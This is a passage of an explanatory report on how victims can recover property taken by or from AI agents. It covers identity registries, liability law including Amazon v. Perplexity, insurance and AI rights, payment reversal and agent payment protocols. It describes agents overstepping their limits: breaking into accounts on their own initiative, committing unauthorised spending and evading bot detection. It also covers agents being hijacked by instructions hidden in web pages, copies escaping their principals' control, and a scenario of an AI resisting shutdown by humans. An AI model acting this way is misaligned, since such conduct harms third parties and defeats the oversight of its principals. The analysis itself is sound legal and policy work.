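Official work has concentrated on agents inside organisations. In February 2026, NIST asked for comments on a possible project to apply existing identity standards to agents, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The project would trace an action to an agent and then to the human who delegated the authority, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* notes that it would not cover external agents from untrusted sources.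 A victim of theft would most need to trace those external agents.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, and NIST still plans a demonstration. In an August post based on those responses, NIST wrote that many of the problems with agents have troubled identity systems for decades. In September, NIST (2026) issued final guidelines on protecting access tokens from attackers. A second post on agents, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed in October.

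The IETF is working on protocols for identifying agents. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that the subject came up repeatedly at the IETF's recent San Francisco meeting. Working groups on OAuth and workload identity discussed it, as did an exploratory session on tracing delegation. In PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026), the official Doug Cossa says that the US government has no unified system across agencies for establishing an agent's identity.

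Otsuka's team reviewed ten standards and official documents in April 2026 and rated only workload identity as ready for use. None of the ten covered an agent's whole life, from enrolment to accountability. The European Union's digital identity wallets, for instance, are for citizens rather than agents.

### Agents that do not want to be found

These schemes mostly assume that the principal will cooperate, but a thief can simply choose not to register. *FP-Agent* (2026) observes that some browsing agents don't identify themselves, which makes voluntary systems such as Web Bot Auth ineffective against them. Some developers sell evasion as a feature. The company BrowserUse, for example, advertises an agent that gets past anti-bot systems and browses "like a human". Investigators can fall back on IP addresses, but these change, and several users may share one.

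Stolen credentials point to the wrong person. A valid signature or token proves only that someone had the key, so if a thief copied it, the trail leads to the victim of the theft. Short-lived certificates leave less time for misuse. AULA goes further by checking, before each evaluation, that the running system matches the registered one, so a stolen credential alone should not be enough. But a thief who controls the machine may be able to tamper with the checking software. Shared keys are a milder problem because they may still lead to the right company, though not to the right agent or employee.

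False accounts defeat any registry that doesn't check who is registering. ERC-8004 bars owners from rating their own agents, but it can't stop an owner from opening a second wallet. Chan's team cites a person who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by streaming generated music from fake accounts. Binding accounts to real people would make this harder, provided that the registrar checks who they are. TRUSTe sold privacy certificates to websites, often without checking the sites. Edelman found in 2009 that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one, presumably because a certificate was more useful to operators with something to hide.

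An empty shell company can pass even an honest check, because it exists and the registry names it correctly, but it has no assets to pay with. *The Agent Economy* notes that agents working through shell companies still depend on human directors or beneficiaries, so there may be a person to pursue. Finding that person requires a separate investigation, and whether they can be made to pay is a separate legal question. Hadfield and Koh's version of legal personhood would address shells more directly by requiring the agent to have assets that a court could seize.

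Copying is another problem for these schemes. Anyone with a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can run many copies of it, and Otsuka and his co-authors conclude that nobody can enforce the uniqueness of an instance without tying it to particular hardware. This does little to weaken a claim for money if all the copies work for one principal, but it matters when a copy has left its principal's control. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites an October 2026 publication in which Anthropic warned that models may be capable of replicating without access to a data centre. AULA can require a cooperative system to register each new copy, but it cannot force registration of an openly available model running on a stranger's computer. It restricts such a copy only when the copy tries to deal with someone who refuses unregistered agents.

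### Refusing unregistered agents

Registration helps to catch thieves only if banks, shops and other agents refuse to deal with unregistered agents, because otherwise a thief loses nothing by not registering. But refusing them costs money. Suppose 600 unregistered agents want to buy from an online shop. Six are thieves who would each cost the shop $100, and the other 594 are honest and would each bring it $2 of profit. Refusing all 600 would save $600 but lose $1,188 of profit, so the shop will let them in. If most of the honest agents later register and only 100 of them remain unregistered, refusal would still save $600 but lose only $200. The shop gains by refusing unregistered agents once fewer than 300 of them are honest.

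Shops may therefore never start refusing unregistered agents voluntarily, although the practice could sustain itself once registration was common. A shop also has little reason to consider the thefts that an agent it admits will commit elsewhere, so shops acting separately will refuse too seldom. A law or a large platform could get the practice started. Chan's group expects platforms to matter most, because customers may be more willing to use a service if they know a person is ultimately responsible for it, as with identity checks on ride-hailing drivers.

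The shop also has to recognise agents. An unregistered agent that is refused can come back posing as a human customer. Businesses that deal only with agents can demand an ID from everyone, but a site that also serves humans has to rely on imperfect detection or make them identify themselves too. Chan and colleagues suggest separate channels for agents, with faster service as an incentive to use them. That would attract honest agents, but thieves would keep using the human channels.

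Identification has privacy costs even when it works. It can expose people to harassment, discourage whistleblowers and make people more reluctant to express new ideas. Attackers could also use leaked logs to learn which agents are worth attacking and which services they use. The usual reply is that an agent can be traceable without its principal's name being public. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it when a legal claim required it, much as internet providers hand over customer details in criminal investigations. AULA's public entries, which omit names, follow the same idea. This arrangement protects better against public exposure than against leaks, since attackers could target the intermediary's files. Victims would also have to go through the intermediary to get the name.

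*The Agent Economy* objects for a different reason, arguing that requiring a human sponsor for every agent keeps agents out of the market as independent participants. It would let agents issue their own identities and build reputations that they could pledge as security for loans, with a permanent record of misconduct as the penalty for default. The measurements of ERC-8004 are strong evidence against relying on this for enforcement now. An agent with a bad record can start again under a new identity, and a good record may cost less than a cent to fake. Hadfield and Koh discuss a model by Pei in which manipulating records always destroys cooperation among long-lived players, although cooperation sometimes survives among "medium-lived" ones. Self-issued identities may still be good enough for tiny purchases, where the possible loss is smaller than the cost of checking a sponsor.

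### The effect on the person route

The chance of tracing a taker depends on who does the taking, so the share of all agents that have registered is a poor guide to it. Let r be the share of takings in which the agent presented an identifier, g the chance that the identifier leads to the right legal person, and u the chance that ordinary investigation finds that person when the identifier does not. The chance of tracing the taker is then

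t = rg + (1 − rg)u

Suppose that 90 per cent of agents have registered but most thieves have not, so that r is only 0.2. With hypothetical values of g = 0.8 and u = 0.1, t is about 0.24, half of the earlier guess. If the other values in the worked example stay the same, the person route succeeds about 10 per cent of the time, down from 21 per cent, and the protected share falls from 0.36 to 0.29. The penalty needed to deter taking rises from 3.4 to 7.7 times the gain.

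If widespread refusal forced most thieves to present an identifier and raised r to 0.8, t would be about 0.68. The protected share would rise to 0.41, and the necessary penalty would fall to 2.3 times the gain. These figures leave out any takings that refusal prevents. They also assume that g stays at 0.8, although thieves who can't avoid registration have more reason to steal credentials.

Better tracing does not help with the later steps of winning a judgment and collecting on it. If thieves responded to compulsory registration by operating through companies with no assets, the chance of tracing an agent, t, could approach 1 while the chance of collecting fell towards zero.

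## Getting a court to recognise the property and hold someone liable

A victim who has traced a thieving agent to a legal person must still show a court that the law protects what the agent took and that this person is liable for the taking. In the worked example, courts hold the traced person liable in 60 per cent of cases. The real chance will vary a great deal with what the agent took and whether anybody told the agent to take it.

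### Who owns what an agent holds

Solicitors Journal notes that AI agents cannot own property because they are not legal persons. Whatever an agent holds therefore belongs to someone else, normally its principal. When one agent robs another, a court treats it as a dispute between their principals. If both agents work for the same company, the court has no dispute to hear. For example, if two purchasing agents at one firm kept seizing each other's computing budget, no court would call it theft, and only the firm could protect one from the other.

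The anarchy assumption fits an agent that has outlived its principal well, because the agent has no legal protection of its own. Suppose an English company gives a trading agent its own cryptocurrency wallet and then dissolves, while the agent keeps running on a prepaid server. The contents of the wallet pass to the Crown as ownerless property. If another agent empties the wallet, the trading agent can't sue, and the Crown's officials won't sue if they don't know the wallet exists.

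The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that American company law already offers a way around the ban on AI agents owning property. Someone could found a limited liability company, write an operating agreement that binds it to follow a program's decisions, and then withdraw, leaving a legal person with no human members. Other scholars dispute his reading of the statutes. Legislators in Utah and Idaho have forbidden recognising AI as a legal person.

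### Which digital things count as property

English law traditionally recognised two kinds of personal property: physical objects, and rights that the holder can enforce only by suing someone, such as a debt. A bitcoin is neither, but the Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025, which covers England, Wales and Northern Ireland, allows a thing to be property even if it belongs to neither category. The Act doesn't list what qualifies, so judges must decide case by case.

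More than half of the US states have adopted Article 12 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on commercial transactions. Article 12 covers electronic records that a person can control, such as bitcoin. A person has control if they can benefit from the record, keep others from doing so, transfer the record, and show that they have these powers. If only the software has access to the key to an agent's wallet, it is unclear whether any person has control.

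Article 12 also favours buyers over victims of theft. Someone who pays for a stolen token in good faith and without notice of the owner's claim takes it free of that claim. The victim can still sue the thief but can't recover the token from the buyer. An agent can therefore prevent recovery of a stolen token by reselling it to an innocent buyer within seconds, even if everyone can see where it went.

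Much of what agents might take from one another, such as compute quota, is not a token. A compute quota is a contractual right to use a cloud provider's machines, so its owner has only the rights that the contract grants. If an intruder uses up the quota, nobody can return the hours, so the victim has to seek money instead. In 1977 Virginia's highest court overturned a student's larceny conviction for using a university computer without permission, because the statute did not cover computer time. The legislature then changed the law.

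Passwords and API keys are information, so the owner still has them after someone copies them. Courts usually focus on the account that the thief used them to access. Data raises a similar difficulty. English judges held in the 1970s that a student who read a stolen exam paper and put it back had not stolen the information in it, and the Court of Appeal decided in 2014 that nobody can possess a database the way they possess goods. Owners of data have to rely on copyright, trade secrets, confidentiality or privacy law instead. Copying also fits poorly with the production-appropriation model, in which one party loses whatever the other takes.

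### Grounds of liability when nobody ordered the theft

The small import firm's agent drained another customer's balance on a trading site. If the firm ordered the theft, it is as liable as if it had used any other tool. The case is harder if a manager told the agent to increase trading profits and the agent worked out for itself how to get into other people's accounts.

The victim might begin with agency law, under which a principal is responsible for what an agent does within its authority. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, distinguishes actual authority, which the principal gives expressly or by implication, from apparent authority, which exists when the principal's conduct leads an outsider reasonably to believe that the agent is authorised. Neither fits a burglary well. Software also isn't a person, and the leading American statement of agency law defines agency as a relationship between two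 persons who both agree to it. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of practitioners and academics, reached a similar conclusion for England and Wales in July 2026. According to Solicitors Journal, it considers vicarious liability, which makes an employer pay for an employee's wrongs, difficult to apply directly to an AI system. An employer may still have to pay for harm that a human employee causes by using AI at work, so the victim might do better to base the claim on the manager's conduct.

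American law offers more for contracts. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract is not invalid merely because an "electronic agent" made it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. The Act leaves courts to decide when it is. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He had authorised it to approach the organisers but not to spend that much. The organisers threatened to bar him when he said he couldn't pay, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

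Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, uses agency law mainly as a guide to what can go wrong. An agent told to turn $100,000 into $1 million, for example, has to decide which platforms it may use, what it must report and whether it may delegate to other agents. Human agents also get incomplete instructions, and principals deal with this through incentives, monitoring and the threat of enforcement. Kolt doubts that these methods will work on software that makes uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. If he is right, a judgment against the import firm will change the agent's behaviour only when the firm can find out what went wrong and fix it.

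To win a negligence claim, the victim has to prove that the firm owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and foreseeably caused the loss. The firm may have been careless if it gave the agent a profit target and unrestricted access to the site with nobody checking its trades. But it can reply that no one could have predicted this particular scheme. The legal scholar Anat Lior argues that misbehaviour by AI systems is foreseeable in general, even when the specific instance isn't. Yao accepts that this helps to establish a duty, but doesn't think it shows how to divide the blame between user and developer.

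Yao's own method is to search the interaction log for the point where the agent left its assigned task. The law already treats employees similarly. An employer is usually liable when a delivery driver causes an accident on a short detour, but not when the driver has gone on a "frolic" of their own. The method depends on a complete and accurate log, which the firm or the developer normally holds, so Yao would make adequate logging part of the developer's duty of care.

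Under product liability law, the developer could be liable without proof of carelessness. The European Union's new directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It will do little for most victims of theft, because it compensates only individuals, and only for injury, damage to property and the destruction of personal data, not for purely financial loss. If a defective agent wrecked someone's home computer, the owner might be compensated, but a company whose trading account it emptied would not be.

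Conversion, the wrong of treating another person's property as one's own, may suit the victim better because an honest mistake is no defence. A firm that finds the tokens in its wallet and refuses to return them can be liable even if nobody meant to steal them. In 2003 an American appeals court held that a registrar could be liable in conversion for giving a domain name to a man who had forged a letter from its owner. English law is less helpful because the House of Lords confined conversion to physical things in 2007, and the 2025 Act did not expressly extend it. A victim there can try claiming unjust enrichment, which requires a person who has received someone else's money to repay it unless they have since changed their position in good faith. Neither claim depends on what an agent intended, but both work only if the proceeds reached the defendant.

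### Blaming the machine

A chatbot on Air Canada's website told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could book a flight to a funeral and claim the bereavement discount afterwards, which was against the airline's policy. Air Canada argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and awarded Moffatt about C$650. The decision is a fair indication of how judges will receive the argument, although it doesn't bind other courts and a company's responsibility for its own website is an easy case.

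California has since put the point into a statute, AB 316, which stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law gives victims no new ground for suing, and Baker McKenzie notes that it preserves other defences, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and comparative fault. The import firm could not defend itself by saying the agent acted autonomously, but it could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

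*Quoine v B2C2*, decided by Singapore's highest court in 2020, shows that liability over trades made by software can depend on what a human knew. A fault at Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange led automated programs to trade with B2C2 at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued. Under the law of mistake, the court had to decide whether B2C2 had known that the other side was trading in error. A majority of the judges looked to what B2C2's programmer knew when writing the software, found no such knowledge, and held that Quoine had broken its contract by cancelling.

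Solicitors Journal points out that B2C2's program always did what its programmer wrote, so the case doesn't settle how to treat an agent that nobody programmed in that sense. If courts extended the rule to such agents, a principal who knew nothing of an agent's strategy might keep profits that a knowing human trader would have had to give up. The case also shows that an agent can gain enormously from another system's malfunction without its principal having legally stolen anything, and enforcement would then protect the gain.

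### Amazon v. Perplexity

Computer-misuse law seems like the obvious remedy when an agent enters an account without permission. The main US federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, lets victims sue and prosecutors bring charges. The first appeal court to apply it to an AI agent did so in a shopping dispute where the account holders had consented to the agent's access but the website had refused it.

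Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional assistant that can shop for a user. Before the launch, Amazon told the company that its AI products were not welcome in Amazon's store. Perplexity declined to send identifying text that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon sued in November 2025, alleging a trespass by "code rather than a lockpick" (complaint quoted in Insurance Journal, 2025).

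Amazon had a helpful precedent from 2016, when the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, ruled for Facebook against a company called Power Ventures. Under that ruling, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarises it, a platform can revoke an outsider's access even where users have willingly shared their passwords, and an outsider who carries on after a cease-and-desist letter breaks the law. On 9 March 2026 the district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is under way. It found that Perplexity probably lacked authorisation, whatever Amazon's customers had allowed. The Ninth Circuit suspended the order about a week later, before it took effect.

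At the appeal hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be handing Perplexity a key that Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers. Judge John Hinderaker asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?", according to a court report on Stockopedia.

The Ninth Circuit set the injunction aside on 4 August. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges read "whoever" as meaning a person. They considered the assistant, "however advanced", a tool, so either Perplexity or the user had accessed Amazon's site. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon, so the judges concluded that the user had accessed the site.

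The judges distinguished *Power Ventures* because that company's own systems had caused messages to be sent on Facebook. They also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, because Amazon's reading could have made ordinary users of AI browsers criminals. A similar Californian statute defines access more broadly, but the judges thought Amazon would probably fail under it for the same reason. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* adds that they found Amazon's evidence of irreparable harm weak and its security concerns unconvincing.

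The judges considered only two statutes, one product and a preliminary record. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes their disclaimer: "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." They expressly did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what the assistant does, and a footnote preserved Amazon's right to regulate access through its terms of service. A case involving an agent with more autonomy, or one whose developer's servers contact a website directly, might be decided differently. Some coverage made the ruling sound much broader, including Rijo (2026), *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, which told retailers and publishers that they now faced agent traffic that "no statute lets them bar".

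Contract claims can succeed where CFAA claims fail. LinkedIn lost a CFAA ruling against hiQ, a company that collected data from its public pages, but later won a claim that hiQ had breached its user agreement. According to Ropes & Gray, the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit on 18 August to rehear the appeal. It argued that the ruling had weakened website owners' ability to set the terms on which "potentially destructive AI agents" enter their systems, as MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* reported. The digital rights group EFF, which had filed a brief in the case, said the ruling was legally and technically correct because users operate the tool. The court denied Amazon's request on 10 September.

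The case then went back to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that its own servers contradicted. That accusation could matter a good deal, because the appeal depended on what Perplexity's servers did.

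After the ruling, a theft victim who wants to hold a person liable has more reason to pursue the user. That makes sense if the user ordered the break-in, but less so if the agent broke into an account on its own initiative. The CFAA requires intentional access, and when the agent acts alone, the user didn't intend the break-in, the developer may not have "accessed" anything, and the agent can't be a defendant. The Ninth Circuit did not have to address that situation. A civil claim under the CFAA also requires at least $5,000 of loss within a year, which could exclude a victim who has lost only a little to each of several agents.

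In comments published with McCarthy's analysis, the legal scholar Eric Goldman asks where the decision leaves users, who might now face claims from websites. He also cites a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster defeated RMG, a supplier of ticket-buying software, although RMG's customers apparently operated the software themselves. On his reading, a developer that helps its users enough may still be the legally responsible actor, but nobody can say in advance how much help is enough.

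### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

Many of these difficulties would disappear if the law made whoever deploys an agent pay for the harm it does, however careful they had been. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority considered this rule, known as strict liability, in a May 2026 discussion paper but reached no firm conclusion. It drew on *Rylands v Fletcher*, the Victorian case that made landowners liable for the escape of dangerous things they had brought onto their land. Some lawyers compare agents to animals. In common-law countries, keepers of wild animals are strictly liable, while keepers of domestic ones usually pay only if they were at fault or knew that the animal was dangerous. By that analogy, ordinary fault rules would still cover a predictable tool with few permissions.

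Critics object that strict liability would discourage useful agents and treat careful and careless deployers alike. The second objection is overstated, since a careful deployer's agents should do less harm and so cost it less in damages. Strict liability also gives deployers a reason to keep agents away from tasks that remain dangerous even under careful supervision. A better objection is that the deployer may be the wrong party to hold liable. If a flaw in the model caused the theft, the developer was better placed to prevent it. The law could let the victim recover from the deployer, who could then claim a contribution from the developer, though a small firm may struggle to win that claim against a large AI company.

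The effect of strict liability on the protected share depends on how many takers investigators can trace. Suppose strict liability raised the chance of a judgment from 60 to 90 per cent. If investigators can trace half of all takers, the protected share rises from 0.36 to 0.43. If they can trace 24 per cent, as in the example where most thieves avoid registration, it rises from 0.29 to 0.32.

A judgment is worth little if the defendant has no assets the court can reach, so some reformers would require deployers to carry insurance, as drivers must. In 2017 the European Parliament recommended exploring compulsory insurance for robots, along with a fund for victims of uninsured ones. If strict liability were in place and insurance raised the chance of collecting from 70 to 95 per cent, the protected share would reach 0.51 with the higher tracing rate and 0.36 with the lower one.

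Those figures depend on insurers paying for thefts. Liability policies usually exclude deliberate wrongdoing by the policyholder, so legislators would have to specify whether that exclusion covers a theft the agent devised on its own. Insurers also dislike losses that occur together, and a flaw in one popular model could produce thousands of claims in a week. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Governments could cover the largest losses, as the United States partly does for nuclear accidents.

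Insurance may also weaken deterrence because the insurer pays for the harm. Insurers can counter this by charging more for badly controlled agents or refusing to cover them, if they can identify them. A principal who intends to steal will probably not buy a policy.

### Rights for AI systems

The 2017 resolution also suggested making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts in AI, robotics and law signed an open letter opposing this, and the European Commission did not pursue the idea. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein revived the subject in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They want AI systems to be able to own property, make contracts and bring tort claims because they think this would make war between humans and AI less likely.

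Salib and Goldstein start from a situation without law. An advanced AI has goals that humans don't share. Humans can switch it off or retrain it, and it may be able to harm them. The two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by disabling the other, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace to conflict. Salib and Goldstein argue that giving the AI a right not to be harmed would change little. Economic rights would let the two sides make many small, profitable exchanges, and the prospect of continuing to trade would give each a reason to leave the other alone. Courts matter because an AI that can't own its earnings or enforce a promise has nothing to gain from trading.

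Whether trade can keep the peace depends on how much it adds and on who would win a fight. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning a war, after which the winner would get 100 a year and the loser nothing. A patient party, to whom the one-off losses from fighting matter little, can expect 50 a year from war, so it will prefer peace if trade gives it 60. But if the AI's chance of winning rises to 90 per cent, it will need more than 90 a year from peace. In Skaperdas's example, two patient rivals fight because victory is permanent, so repeated dealings alone can't be relied on to prevent war.

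Salib and Goldstein's defenders can point to comparative advantage. Even a party that is better at everything gains by buying some things from others and concentrating on what it does best. Comparative advantage guarantees some gain from trade, but it doesn't guarantee that the stronger side would gain more by trading than by taking what it wants.

A more immediate objection is that principals would use AI persons as shields against liability, as they can already use empty companies. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant raised this danger in 2017. Lawmakers could require minimum assets or insurance, and could also keep an AI person's human owner liable for any shortfall. The Algorithmic Corporation, which Salib and Goldstein later proposed with Arbel, would protect victims better if its owner had to cover the shortfall.

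Rights to own and trade would also let AI systems accumulate wealth, which they could use to hire lawyers, lobby governments or buy more computing power. A legislature could tax that wealth or limit what AI persons may buy. But a legislature with the power to do this could also confiscate everything, and an AI that expected confiscation would have little reason to rely on its rights.

The principals of most AI agents now in use can already go to court on the agents' behalf, so Salib and Goldstein's assumption of anarchy does not describe those agents. Their argument is more relevant to an agent that has escaped its principal or pursues its own goals, since no legal person will sue to protect what that agent holds.

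## Freezing or reversing a payment

A victim who can't find anyone to sue may still recover stolen money from whoever is holding it. The worked example assumed that in 30 per cent of cases an intermediary freezes traceable property in time. The real figure depends largely on the payment rail, the system that carried the money.

### From cards to bitcoin

Card payments are the easiest to undo. Suppose a thief's agent uses a stolen card number to buy $900 of software from an online shop. When the cardholder complains, the bank that issued the card files a chargeback, which takes the $900 back from the shop through the card network. The shop can contest the chargeback, but it normally bears the loss on an online sale, and the thief keeps the software. A chargeback takes money from the thief only if the thief is the seller, such as when their agent collects payment for goods it never delivers.

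How a bank transfer can be reversed depends on who started it. If a company pulls money from an American consumer's account by direct debit without permission, the consumer's bank can generally return the debit for up to 60 days. If the instruction came from the payer's side, the payer's bank has to ask the receiving bank to return the money. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* tells victims to request a recall as soon as they notice the fraud, along with a letter that protects the receiving bank if the claim proves wrong. An FBI team checks whether the case meets its criteria and, if so, asks the receiving bank to freeze the account.

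A consumer may get a refund even if the recall fails. *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025) sets out the American limits under Regulation E. A customer who reports a stolen debit card or access code within two business days of learning of the theft loses at most $50. A customer who misses that deadline but reports within 60 days of the relevant bank statement loses at most $500. After that, the customer may have to bear all further losses that a prompt report would have prevented. Carelessness, such as writing the PIN on the card, doesn't raise these limits. But Regulation E covers only accounts for personal or household use. A business normally bears the loss if its bank followed a commercially reasonable security procedure, so the small import firm would have much less protection than its manager has on a personal account.

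Instant payments arrive within seconds and are final. In the United States, the payer's bank can ask for the money back, but the receiving side doesn't have to agree. Since October 2024, Britain has required banks to reimburse most consumers whom fraudsters trick into sending an instant payment, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks split the cost. Nobody has yet settled whether the rule applies when the fraudster tricked the customer's agent without the customer's knowledge.

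A stablecoin is a digital token that a company issues and promises to redeem at a fixed value, usually one dollar. The two largest issuers, Tether and Circle, can each blacklist an address, which stops the tokens there from moving. Tether can also destroy the frozen tokens and issue new ones to their rightful owner. Tether often freezes tokens at the request of police, whereas Circle generally waits for a legal order. The GENIUS Act, a US law enacted in July 2025, requires issuers to be able to freeze their tokens and to obey lawful orders to do so. It takes effect no later than 18 January 2027.

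Bitcoin and ether have no issuer that could freeze them, so a victim can hope to freeze stolen coins only once the thief deposits them with an exchange or another firm that holds customers' coins.

| Rail | Who can undo the payment | What they act on | Time available | Who usually bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card | The cardholder's bank | The customer's claim, which the shop can contest | Usually 120 days | The shop, for online sales |
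| Bank transfer | The receiving bank | A recall request and a fraud report | Until the recipient moves the money | The consumer's bank if the transfer was unauthorised; otherwise the payer |
| Instant payment | The receiving bank, often only if the recipient agrees | The same | Often minutes | The same, though UK banks refund most consumers who were tricked |
| Stablecoin | The issuer | A court order or police request | Until the thief swaps the tokens | The owner |
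| Bitcoin or ether | Only a firm that comes to hold the coins | A court order or police request | Until the thief withdraws them | The owner |

### How agents prove that they may pay

Whoever decides on a refund has to know whether the account holder authorised the payment. *The Agent With Your Credit Card* (tianpan.co, 2026) explains that card networks assume the person presenting a card is the cardholder or someone physically holding the card. They have no category for an absent cardholder whose software is shopping. Several new schemes try to fill that gap by including a record of the account holder's permission with the payment.

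Google's Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, has the most explicit record. Suppose Maria asks her agent to buy a concert ticket for less than $200 while she sleeps. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* specification, the agent first drafts two "open" mandates, one covering what it may buy and the other how it may pay. Maria then sees the limits and signs the mandates on a screen that runs no language model. The signed mandates contain the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them, and they should expire as soon as the task allows.

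When the agent finds a ticket for $180, the seller sends it a signed description of the order. The agent uses its own key to sign two "closed" mandates for that exact order. Each contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the seller's description, so changing the seat or price would invalidate the mandates. The firm that holds Maria's payment details checks the payment mandate against her limits before releasing a credential, and the seller checks the checkout mandate. Both then issue receipts. If Maria had been awake, she could have approved the final order herself.

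The specification treats the agent as a potential attacker and requires deterministic code to do the checking. But one safeguard depends on the agent's honesty, the rule that it must not present an open mandate a second time unless the first attempt was rejected. A dishonest agent could try to spend Maria's $200 at two shops at once, and neither shop would know about the other. The firm releasing the credential could catch this if it kept track of the mandates it had seen. AP2 also does not cover how one agent passes a mandate to another or how to resolve disputes.

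Visa and Mastercard have built their agent programmes on tokens, which are substitute card numbers. The network issues a token for a particular agent and can restrict where and how the agent spends. TinyFish's *when the first agent purchase gets disputed* notes that Visa already requires the cardholder's payment instructions to be recorded and order confirmations to be kept for 120 days. According to Chargeflow, a company that handles disputes for merchants, Visa's rules of 24 October 2026 added duties for agent platforms but no separate rules for disputes. Visa's consultants write that payments without a human present need new ways to sign intentions and assign liability.

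OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol, launched in 2025, uses a token that is valid for one seller, up to a set amount and for a limited time. OpenAI shelved its original checkout inside ChatGPT early in 2026 and returned in November with ChatGPT Wallet. Wagman (2026) reports in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* that a human still has to approve every purchase. This makes it easy to prove that the user authorized a purchase, but the user has to do part of the agent's job.

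The Legal Context Protocol records contract terms, which the payment schemes mostly omit. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) describes it as an open standard that logs the terms a merchant offered and those the agent accepted. The protocol also halts expensive or unfamiliar purchases until a person signs off. The log would help Maria show that her agent had accepted a non-refundable ticket, though it wouldn't by itself entitle her to a refund.

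Coinbase's x402 is much simpler. An agent requests a file or a service, and the server replies with web status code 402, "Payment Required", a price and an address. The agent signs a stablecoin transfer and sends the request again. A service called a facilitator checks the signature and puts the payment on a blockchain, and the server delivers. The signature doesn't show who used the wallet's key or what the principal wanted, and there is no chargeback. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) warns that agents looking for lower fees may move payments to systems like x402 without their users realising what protection they have given up. Banks would lose business from such a shift, but the warning is sound, because an agent that compares only prices will ignore the value of refund rights.

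### When an agent exceeds its instructions

Wagman imagines an agent with $5,000 to plan a family holiday. It books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, and it accepts a counteroffer from the airline's agent that drops the checked bags. Every payment is within the budget, and every seller delivers what the agent ordered.

The family's bank would see the amounts, the sellers and valid credentials. With AP2, it might also learn from the payment mandate that an agent was involved and whether a human was present, according to PayPal's account of the protocol. The order details are in the checkout mandate, which the seller and the shopping agent hold. The current version of AP2 has no automatic way to retrieve the checkout mandate, though its designers say one would be very useful. Even with both mandates, the bank could check the purchase only against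 limits that someone had written down. If nobody had entered the dates, the purchase would look fully authorised.

Under existing rules, the outcome of a payment dispute depends mainly on whether the customer authorised the payment. SHAZAM's *Reg E and Unauthorized EFT Claims* quotes the official interpretation of US Regulation E, under which a customer who lends a card to a relative or co-worker is fully liable if that person spends more than agreed, unless the customer has already told the bank that the person no longer has permission.

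It is unclear whether software counts as such a helper. *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, from the US consumer finance regulator (CFPB), defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation. An agent is neither, so a customer could argue that the rule about helpers doesn't apply. But the same text defines an unauthorised transfer as one that a person other than the consumer initiates. If the agent isn't a person, its transfer may not qualify as unauthorised either. The customer could say that the company running the agent initiated the transfer, but the customer gave that company the password, so the rule about helpers would apply again. A customer has a better case if an outsider hijacked the agent, for instance with instructions hidden in a web page, because Regulation E protects people whose card or password a thief obtained by fraud. Even then, the bank might reply that the hijacker never had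 the password.

Credit-card customers have somewhat more protection. The card issuer has to prove that the user had "actual, implied, or apparent authority", and the Consumer Bankers Association calls it unclear at best whether permission to shop gives an agent that authority. Federal rules also let credit-card holders dispute charges for goods that a seller failed to deliver as agreed. Debit-card holders don't have that right under federal rules, but the card networks' own rules often give it to them. None of this helps the family in Wagman's example, where the sellers did everything they had agreed to do.

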